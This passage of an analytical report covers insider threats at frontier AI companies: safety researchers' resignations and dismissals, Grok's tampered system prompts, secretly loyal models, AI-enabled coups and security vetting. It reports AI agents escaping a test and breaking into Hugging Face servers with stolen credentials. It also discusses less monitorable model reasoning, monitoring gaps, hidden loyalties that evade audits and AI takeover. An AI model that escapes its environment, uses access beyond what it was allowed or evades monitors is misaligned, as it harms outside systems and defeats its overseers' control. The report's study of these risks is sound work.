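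The same method also made models far more useful, which helped speed up the race to build them. Better control can let a reckless company sell a system it would otherwise have had to hold back. Other knowledge is plainly dangerous to spread, such as which behaviour a company's monitoring misses. Someone who knows that could tamper with a model without setting off an alarm, or train one to pass the tests.

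Alignment researchers usually have both kinds of knowledge, and no court order can separate the two. A company can separate them in advance by publishing its training methods and general findings while telling few people what its monitoring fails to detect. It should also fix those gaps, because the people who know about them will eventually change jobs.

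## Safety researchers who resign, warn outsiders or are dismissed

A safety researcher may see showing a worrying document to an outside expert as part of the job, while the employer may see it as a leak, even if they agree on what happened. Outsiders need details to judge a warning, but confidentiality agreements cover those details. Between April 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI dismissed at least five people over how they allegedly handled information. Other researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and publicly criticised their employers.

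### Leopold Aschenbrenner's two documents

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, but could not establish what the two had leaked.

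Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview that June, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines in *OpenAI #8*. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or key methods. After a serious security incident, he sent it to some members of the board. He says human resources gave him a formal warning for this and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist.

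The alleged leak concerned a different document, about the safety measures future AI would require. Aschenbrenner had shown it to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive, and that colleagues often shared drafts this way. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also says OpenAI told him it dismissed him, instead of warning him again, because of the memo.

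OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation", and it disputed his description of its defences. Nobody outside has seen the document he shared, so we can't check whether he removed enough.

The memo stayed inside the company, and directors who oversee security need to know when security is weak. Aschenbrenner shared the other document with outsiders, so OpenAI could treat that as a breach even if the contents were harmless. A company that punishes only unauthorised sharing with outsiders still lets its employees warn the board. If he is right about why he was dismissed, OpenAI also punished him for warning the board.

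### Exit agreements that barred criticism

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Decoder, summarising Vox's reporting, counts at least seven departures since November 2023 among employees working on the safety of very advanced AI.

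Weeks later OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on safety decisions. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) presents it as a new team with the same task as the old Superalignment team, but that team had done research.

That May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported one reason why few of the people who left OpenAI had criticised it. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel shares they had already earned or exclude them from share sales. Employees could sell only when the company arranged a sale, so exclusion alone could make the shares almost worthless. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and estimated he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

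Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so. The journalist Kelsey Piper then published company documents that contained the clause and that he had signed. On 23 May 2024, OpenAI began releasing former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because employees had to decide whether to sign without knowing what the company would do. It also did nothing for security, since a confidentiality agreement already covered OpenAI's secrets and the promise not to disparage further restricted only opinions and facts that were already public.

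### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". For example, a researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to train usually has no crime to report, because training it is legal.

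The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted staff to be free to criticise in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

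That last request lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. An employee with a grudge could decide this too early, and a company can't make a method secret again once it is public. But if only the company can decide whether its channels have failed, it will rarely admit that they have. The signatories tried to limit the problem by accepting that people should use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed.

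### Two resignations in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real computer systems. The two announcements came about a week apart, and the resignations that followed were partly a reaction to these events.

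Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but did not accuse either company of faking it. He also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

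Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was above 10%, a number nobody can check against past cases. He also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This statement is stronger evidence, since he is one of the people who would draw up the plan.

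David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture broken and argued that AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant. He wrote that OpenAI's approach of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

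OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August and divided the work among other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Two years earlier, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* had described this pattern, in which executives lose interest in a safety team, dissolve it and declare its work everyone's responsibility. But spreading safety staff across product teams can put them closer to the decisions, so a dissolved team doesn't prove that a company does less safety work.

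Press accounts of both resignations describe opinions and general observations and give no sign that either man revealed technical secrets, so neither resignation was a defection.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The dismissals that became public on 1 October are harder to judge. OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. In the Associated Press report published by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

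OpenAI did not publish the policies or say what information was involved. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models, to investigate the break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

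On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each posted an explanation on social media.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | What the dispute concerns | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules |
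| Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep models monitorable | Contacts with people outside OpenAI | Senior staff supported the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing |
| Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases | Access to an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal orally, not in writing. Wang says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, but Wang's email access has no obvious connection to that.

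Part of the dispute concerns a leak that the three deny being behind. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that might make such monitoring harder. Two days later OpenAI launched the model and itself disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable", according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). Korbak and colleagues, who wanted more openness about this risk, say they don't know who leaked and that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

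OpenAI's and the researchers' accounts could both be partly true. Written rules may have forbidden what Korbak sent to METR, even if managers expected close contact and nobody enforced the rules. Korbak and colleagues wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time", which fits poorly with OpenAI's phrase "clear policies". The messages and the rules in force when they were sent would settle most of this, but neither side has published them.

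When many people break a loosely enforced rule, an employer can choose whom to punish. Judging the dismissal therefore depends on whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who handled information the same way but had never raised a safety concern. An earlier case is hard to judge for the same reason. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in early 2026 after she opposed a plan for erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

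### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has given certain employees of frontier developers narrow protection since January 2026. It forbids developers to retaliate against these employees for reporting a danger, or to use contracts to prevent such reports.

California's frontier AI act protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in the same kind of role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths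 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Applied to the acts in this section, the list of recipients matters most. (Aschenbrenner's case came before the law, so his rows are hypothetical.)

| Act | Is the recipient on SB 53's list? |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner sends a memo to directors | Probably |
| Aschenbrenner shows a document to outside researchers | No |
| Coxon posts on X | No |
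| Robinson writes in The Atlantic | No |
| Korbak talks to METR | No |
| A safety researcher writes to the attorney general | Yes |

Coxon also worked on pretraining and is probably not among the protected employees. Korbak's defence does not depend on SB 53, because he says OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR. The law would matter to him only if he could show that OpenAI punished him for reporting to someone on the list.

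Under SB 53, an employee who qualifies for protection must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it and brief their directors every quarter.

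An older California law protects employees in any job, but only when they report a suspected breach of the law. Federal trade secret law has a similar limit, giving immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report suspected lawbreaking.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting employees and contractors nationwide who report a substantial danger to the public, even where no law forbids the conduct. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. It would protect reports to regulators, Congress and the employer, but not to the press. Congress has not passed the bill.

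### Do secrecy rules deter legitimate warnings?

The clearest evidence that OpenAI staff were discouraged from speaking out comes from 2024. Under the company's exit agreements, former employees could lose money for criticizing it, and every current OpenAI employee who signed the "right to warn" letter signed anonymously. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about risks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI that October, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons.

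Most of these witnesses had fallen out with the company, and nobody can count the warnings that people decided not to give. But people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to voice general worries about AI under their own names. Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public while leading a team at Anthropic, and Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

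Secrecy rules probably discourage specific warnings more than general ones. An employee can say that AI is dangerous without revealing anything, but saying that a particular monitoring system misses a particular kind of behaviour discloses something the company has good reason to keep from spies. Unclear rules make this worse, because cautious employees will avoid saying even things that are allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear written rules would also help the company, which could then discipline real breaches without frightening everyone else.

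### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also authorise outsiders to see what its employees see. METR's investigation for OpenAI covered a single incident, but on 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. Their letter urged the company to keep Altman's promise.

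If their agreement with the company allowed it, evaluators with that access could lawfully tell the public about a danger that an employee might lose a job for revealing. Their careers would not depend on the company, and they could compare its public statements with what they see. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily could also end the arrangement, and SB 53 would not protect them because they are not the company's employees.

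The evaluators would also be insiders, able to copy or remember secrets. Suppose that 50 people can see a sensitive system and that each has a 0.1% chance of defecting in a year, the invented figure from the first section. Adding six evaluators would raise the chance of at least one defection from 4.9% to 5.4%. That increase is small enough to accept in return for an independent witness, if the company vets and monitors the evaluators as it does its own staff. But if one small non-profit worked inside several frontier companies, a foreign intelligence service that broke into it might learn about all of them. The non-profit could reduce this risk by using separate teams and leaving technical material on the companies' own systems.

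### Leaving and staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter urging people who truly prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. He argued that safety work at these companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He described how he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. He quoted Coxon's remark that many colleagues have accepted the race as inevitable and try to make their own part of it safer.

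Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all the information and resources that insiders have. He has an interest in what they decide, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is building an alternative kind of AI and wants to hire insiders. But he had been warning about these risks for years before he founded it.

The argument for leaving is stronger for pretraining researchers like Coxon, who make a company's models more capable, than for alignment researchers, who try to control them. An alignment researcher's replacement may worry less about the dangers. If Bengio persuaded only safety staff to leave, the companies could carry on at nearly the same speed, with fewer people looking for dangers and fewer employees whom SB 53 protects.

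People who leave can speak more freely, but their knowledge soon becomes outdated. Coxon can describe Anthropic as it was in September 2026, but he won't have access to the next model. Hubinger's reply drew attention because he still had his job. Staff who stay also keep some collective power, which those who leave one at a time give up. OpenAI's employees showed this power in November 2023 when they threatened to resign together.

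Joe Benton took a third course when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explains that he doubts politicians will restrain AI while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". He wants stricter incident reporting and independent checks on whether companies meet their own safety standards. At METR he can pursue these goals without working for a developer, but few people could do the same because companies are unlikely to admit many evaluators.

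For most alignment researchers, the case for staying depends on whether they can report a danger without losing their jobs and sometimes change a decision. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees weakened that case, even if the company had good grounds, because colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves.

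## Unauthorised changes to Grok and insiders at the top

The disputes at OpenAI concerned information that employees passed to outsiders. Tampering is a different kind of insider threat. By its own account, Elon Musk's company xAI had this happen at least twice in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot it runs on the social network X. The changes in February and May were to the system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave.

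### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

Days after xAI released Grok 3, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its system prompt, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. The prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI removed the line after users complained. Because the model was so new, the line had probably been in its prompt for less than a week.

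Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led xAI's engineering, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that "Elon was not involved at any point" and that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read the prompt.

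Babuschkin was right that openness helped, since a stranger found the line within days. But the employee's previous job does not explain the two problems in his account: one employee could change the instructions for every user without a second person's approval, and xAI reversed the change only after outsiders pointed it out.

### May 2025: "white genocide"

According to xAI, somebody changed the prompt for Grok's reply account on X in the early hours of 14 May. Grok began bringing up "white genocide", an unfounded claim about the killing of white South Africans, in answers to unrelated questions. The replies were public, so X users noticed quickly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the episode lasted several hours.

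xAI's statement, which IT-Online quotes, says the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". By then the company had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to prevent employees from changing them without review. It also promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change was made, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* points out.

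### Which promises xAI kept

xAI did publish its prompts, and xAI's GitHub page lists them in a public collection called grok-prompts. In July 2025, however, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this text did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he suggested making the updates automatic. Until then, anyone who relied on the public copy could miss the very instruction that mattered.

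There is no comparable outside evidence about the compulsory review or the monitoring team. If the team was operating by July, it did not prevent the antisemitic posts.

| Claim about the 2025 changes | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The February prompt contained the line about Musk and Trump | Users' screenshots, confirmed by xAI |
| An employee added it without asking anyone | xAI's word |
| The employee had come from OpenAI | xAI's word |
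| Musk was not involved in February | xAI's word |
| Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated answers | Public posts |
| Somebody got around a review process in May | xAI's word |
| xAI investigated the May change thoroughly | xAI's word |

Many people doubted xAI's explanation in May, according to *Make The Prompt Public*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The company had already blamed a rogue employee once, and its owner, Elon Musk, is a South African with strong political views. Those views give him a possible motive but do not show that he ordered anything. Grok often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues, which would be odd if he controlled its politics closely. An employee might also have tried to please him without being asked.

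The wording of the May prompt is uncertain. The circulating version came from Grok's output, and language models' output often includes made-up details of this kind. AI Futures Project mentions a suggestion that the instruction was added through a separate tool, in which case publishing the prompt would not have revealed it.

### Why changes made in training are harder to see

A system prompt is ordinary text that an employee can change in minutes, and anyone who gets a copy can read the new line and delete it. Training changes the model's billions of weights, and nobody can point to the one that holds a political opinion. AI Futures Project describes how developers turn a document about desired behaviour into thousands of example questions and answers, then train the model on them for weeks or months. A biased set of examples could produce a bias that never appears in the prompt. Training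 in a bias takes more planning than editing a prompt on impulse, but the result can be much subtler.

An auditor with enough answers could find a bias that no single user would notice. Suppose a fair model gives favourable answers about its maker half the time, and an altered one does so 55% of the time. In 20 answers, we would expect ten favourable ones from the fair model and eleven from the altered one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 10,000 answers, we would expect 5,000 and 5,500, and chance would rarely move either figure by more than about 100.

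In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 question templates, for a total of about 108,000 combinations. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were disproportionately gentle about their own makers, while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such pattern. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

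The bias could be deliberate, a side effect of training choices, or a tendency that developed without anyone intending it. Finke and Casper's experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so it gives no evidence that an insider tampered with any of the models. One of their news stories concerned Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza, a behaviour that also served Musk's influence, whether or not anyone had asked for it.

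### From biased answers to a hidden loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Researchers have already built small-scale examples that tests based only on a model's answers do not detect.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what the leader of an AI company or a government could do with much more capable AI. They note that people who seize power need help from many others, who can refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. If it does, a leader would need help from far fewer people,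 and whoever controls the AI would decide whom it obeys.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey no one else. Leaders of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into widely used models, including military ones. Or a small group could keep the most capable models for its own use and gain an advantage in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They argue that even an established democracy would be vulnerable.

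The arithmetic is the reverse of the first section's calculation about defectors. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of k people, each of whom independently refuses with probability 5%. The chance that everyone complies is

0.95^k

If each person independently had a 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance that nobody refuses would be about 8% for 50 people and about 77% for five. The 5% is invented, and real refusals are not independent, because people often wait to see what their colleagues do. A company that gives fewer people access to its models reduces the chance of theft, but it also reduces the number of people who might refuse an order from the top. OpenAI's staff could overrule their board in November 2023 because the company could not run without them, and AI labour would weaken that kind of leverage.

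Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%, according to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution. This figure is a judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to adopt rules against using models to seize power, and to enforce them against senior staff too. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. They say governments should restrict their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers.

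### Would it work?

A would-be dictator would have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that someone who hands this much power to AI systems, with few people left to control them, makes it easy for the systems to take power themselves. That risk might deter a careful leader, but a reckless one could try anyway, exposing everyone else to the dangers of both a coup and an AI takeover.

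AI models doing employees' work could also refuse illegal orders. AI Futures Project hopes that a model with sound values would do so even if the order came from the chief executive of the company that made it. Such a model might refuse more reliably than frightened employees. But the people who train it decide whether it has those values, so Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on who can change the training and who would find out if they did.

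*AI-Enabled Coups* focuses on leaders, but other attackers may be more likely. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, ranks foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. It also notes that junior researchers have direct access to training data and weights, and attract less attention than an executive would.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) presents company leaders and states as the greater concern, but argues that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than bad goals that a model develops by accident. One reason is that a hidden loyalty has a beneficiary, so auditors can test whether a model is loyal to particular people. The post counts about 25 high-priority suspects, or between 500 and 2,000 people if auditors include every insider with access to training systems. A company can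 also monitor the instructions its staff give to AIs that do research, which are easier to read than the AIs' own work.

Models from different companies are also unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so a customer can have them check one another. This would fail if one attacker reached every company, or if one company's model got so far ahead that no rival's model could check its work. According to the post, the second outcome is more likely than not. Finally, once investigators trace a hidden loyalty to the person behind it, the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model.

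The last defence fails when the culprit decides who is dismissed. Monitoring staff instructions has the same weakness if the chief executive can tell the monitoring team to stop.

### Controls that executives run

Executives run most controls on insiders. They set the rules on access, appoint the security chief and decide whom to investigate. A two-person rule offers little protection if one person can fire the other. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can also often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

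The word "unauthorised" is also less useful for describing changes made by a company's leaders, because they decide what is authorised. An engineer who adds a line to Grok's prompt without approval breaks company policy, but the chief executive can make the same line policy by approving it, with the same effect on users. Criminal law may not help much either. Banerjee and Aarne believe that no court has yet decided whether the main US computer-crime statute covers employees who use their legitimate access to alter a model.

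A board's power to dismiss the chief executive was not enough at OpenAI in 2023, and it is even weaker where the chief executive controls the votes that elect the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Directors also need information that does not come through the chief executive. They could get some of it from a security chief who reports directly to them and whom only they can dismiss.

In 2026, six American companies agreed to hire outside auditors, who do not depend on the chief executive for promotion but do depend on the company for access and usually for their fees. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a warning about executives without accountability. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators exposed the fraud in 2015, after university researchers had measured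 the cars' exhaust on the road. The AI equivalent of those road tests would be for auditors to choose their own tests and examine the model that customers actually use.

*Secret loyalties in government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that federal agencies have good reason to check whether models favour their developers or a foreign power, but no incentive to check whether models favour the executive branch itself. The agencies' evaluations are classified, and no independent body checks for loyalty to the executive branch. An auditor who answers to a legislature or a court would have fewer reasons to avoid this check.

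When a company publishes the rules for its models' behaviour, anyone can check the rules and whether the models follow them. AI Futures Project contrasts a rule that a model must always obey the chief executive with one that it should follow the company's normal procedures and never do anything illegal or unethical. If the company must publish the document, outsiders can object to the first kind of rule before a powerful model is trained to follow it. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to steer users towards an agenda through selective emphasis. Finke and Casper's results suggest that its models don't fully comply, and because the rule is public, outsiders can call that a violation.

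A company could publish one document and train its AI on another. AI Futures Project expects fraud law and protected whistleblowers to deter this, because members of the alignment team would know. But Volkswagen's engineers knew about its emissions-cheating software, and the cars stayed on sale for about six years. The defence also weakens as AI takes over the alignment team's work.

A tamper-proof log could preserve evidence even if nobody speaks up. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve each new model before release, and the company to record who approved it, what tests it passed and how it was meant to behave. The company would also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it to check regularly that the model in use matches the approved version. This works for a finished model, but during training the weights change constantly, so there is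 no fixed version to compare. Banerjee and Aarne say that verification during training needs more research.

The log would constrain a chief executive only if someone outside the company, such as an auditor, received a copy of each entry as soon as it was made. xAI could then have let that auditor confirm which account made the February and May changes to Grok's prompt, and whether anyone had approved them. The log would not show a superior's spoken request for a change, so the auditor would still need to question employees who could speak without fear of losing their jobs.

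## Screening people: what vetting and reliability programmes catch and miss

Vetting means checking people's background and conduct before and during their access to a model. It aims to keep dangerous people away from the model, whereas logs and auditors can help establish who altered it. Governments have vetted staff for decades, and some security experts now want AI companies to do the same.

### How a security clearance works

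A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see secret information. An American applicant first fills out a long form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests, and lying on it is a crime. Investigators take fingerprints and check police and credit records. For the higher levels they also interview the applicant, neighbours and former colleagues, and some agencies add a polygraph (lie detector) test. An official then weighs the whole record. A debt matters little if the applicant has declared it and paid it off, but hiding one can lead the official to deny the clearance.

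*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a review of American research on insiders, quotes the 1995 executive order that set the standard for access to classified information. Only US citizens qualify, and their history must "affirmatively" indicate loyalty, honesty and sound judgement, so a clean record alone is not enough.

For decades, the government reinvestigated holders of Top Secret clearances only every five years. Between investigations, it relied mainly on them to report their own problems, and some convicted spies said they had seen the interval as an opportunity to misbehave. The government has since moved towards continuous vetting, which draws on sources such as arrest, travel and financial records.

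### The Human Reliability Program

People who work with American nuclear weapons, or with large amounts of weapons-usable material, need a clearance and are also screened under the Human Reliability Program (HRP), which looks for people who have become unreliable through illness, drink, drugs or stress. *What Is the HRP?*, a Department of Energy brochure for employees, describes the steps in the screening.

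A candidate must first hold a Q clearance, which allows access to Top Secret nuclear information. The supervisor then reviews the candidate's conduct, a doctor does a medical assessment, and a psychologist tests and interviews the candidate. The candidate also takes drug and alcohol tests. A manager considers the results and makes a recommendation, a security specialist reviews the personnel file, and a senior official decides.

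Staff repeat most of this every 12 months, but take the psychological test only every third year. They also take unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. Under the Department of Energy's 2018 update of the rules, *Human Reliability Program*, people in certain posts also undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph, at least every five years.

Between these checks, staff must report their own illnesses and medication, and any worrying behaviour by colleagues. The brochure's examples include money troubles, repeated absence, uncontrolled anger and signs of unusual stress. A supervisor with good reason to doubt someone's reliability must stop that person's work immediately, bar them from the area even under escort, and explain why in writing within 24 hours. Removal does not in itself reduce the person's pay.

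The department can then reinstate the person, order a remedy such as rehabilitation, or revoke the certification. Someone whose certification is revoked can ask for a hearing and bring witnesses and a lawyer, but a rejected applicant cannot. Since 2018, a removal has also had to be based on a behaviour or condition listed in the rules, so a supervisor's dislike is not enough. These protections probably help security too, because people may report a colleague more readily if the result is paid leave and a fair hearing. Jack Teixeira's superiors kept quiet partly because they feared an overreaction.

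The US military runs a similar programme for people who handle nuclear weapons. In 1977 it covered about 119,000 people and removed nearly 5,000 of them (about 4%), most often for drug use. The removals show that the programme found many people who were unfit to handle nuclear weapons, but not that any of them would have stolen or sabotaged one.

Some of these checks would suit an AI company better than others. Checks for drinking matter less there than where people handle explosives, because a drunk technician can quickly cause a disaster, while colleagues can usually reverse a hung-over programmer's bad code. Debts and undisclosed foreign contacts matter in both settings, because an outsider can use them to recruit someone.

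### What 209 known spies had in common

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for the Defense Department research centre PERSEREC, covers 209 Americans who spied or tried to. Most were convicted. The others include people who fled or died before trial but against whom there was clear evidence. Herbig groups them by when they began.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
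|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Money was the main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Resentment, usually about work, was the main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Stopped before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Held no clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |

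Across all three periods, 120 of the 207 people known to have either volunteered to spy or been recruited were volunteers, as Fuchs and Hall were. Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. Clearance investigators look hard for secrets that could expose someone to blackmail, so the low number could mean that blackmail is rare or that vetting keeps vulnerable people out.

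Of the 155 people who passed on information, 56 did so for at least five years. Discovery could take even longer. In 1983, Cuba recruited Marta Rita Velazquez, who later became a lawyer for several US government agencies. The FBI learned of her only in 2002, when another Cuban agent confessed.

About a third of the spies reportedly had trouble with debt. In the six months before they began spying, about one in ten had marital problems and a similar share separated or divorced. Herbig warns that the true figures may be higher because much of this information is missing. While spying, 21% showed wealth that their known income could not explain.

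Many loyal people also have debts, and Herbig did not compare spies with loyal employees. About 200 of the more than 20 million people who have held clearances since the Second World War have been convicted of spying, or roughly 1 in 100,000. If one in ten loyal clearance holders had trouble with debt (an invented figure), learning that someone was in debt would raise the chance that they were a spy from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000. A risk that low might justify talking to them about money, but hardly accusing them of spying.

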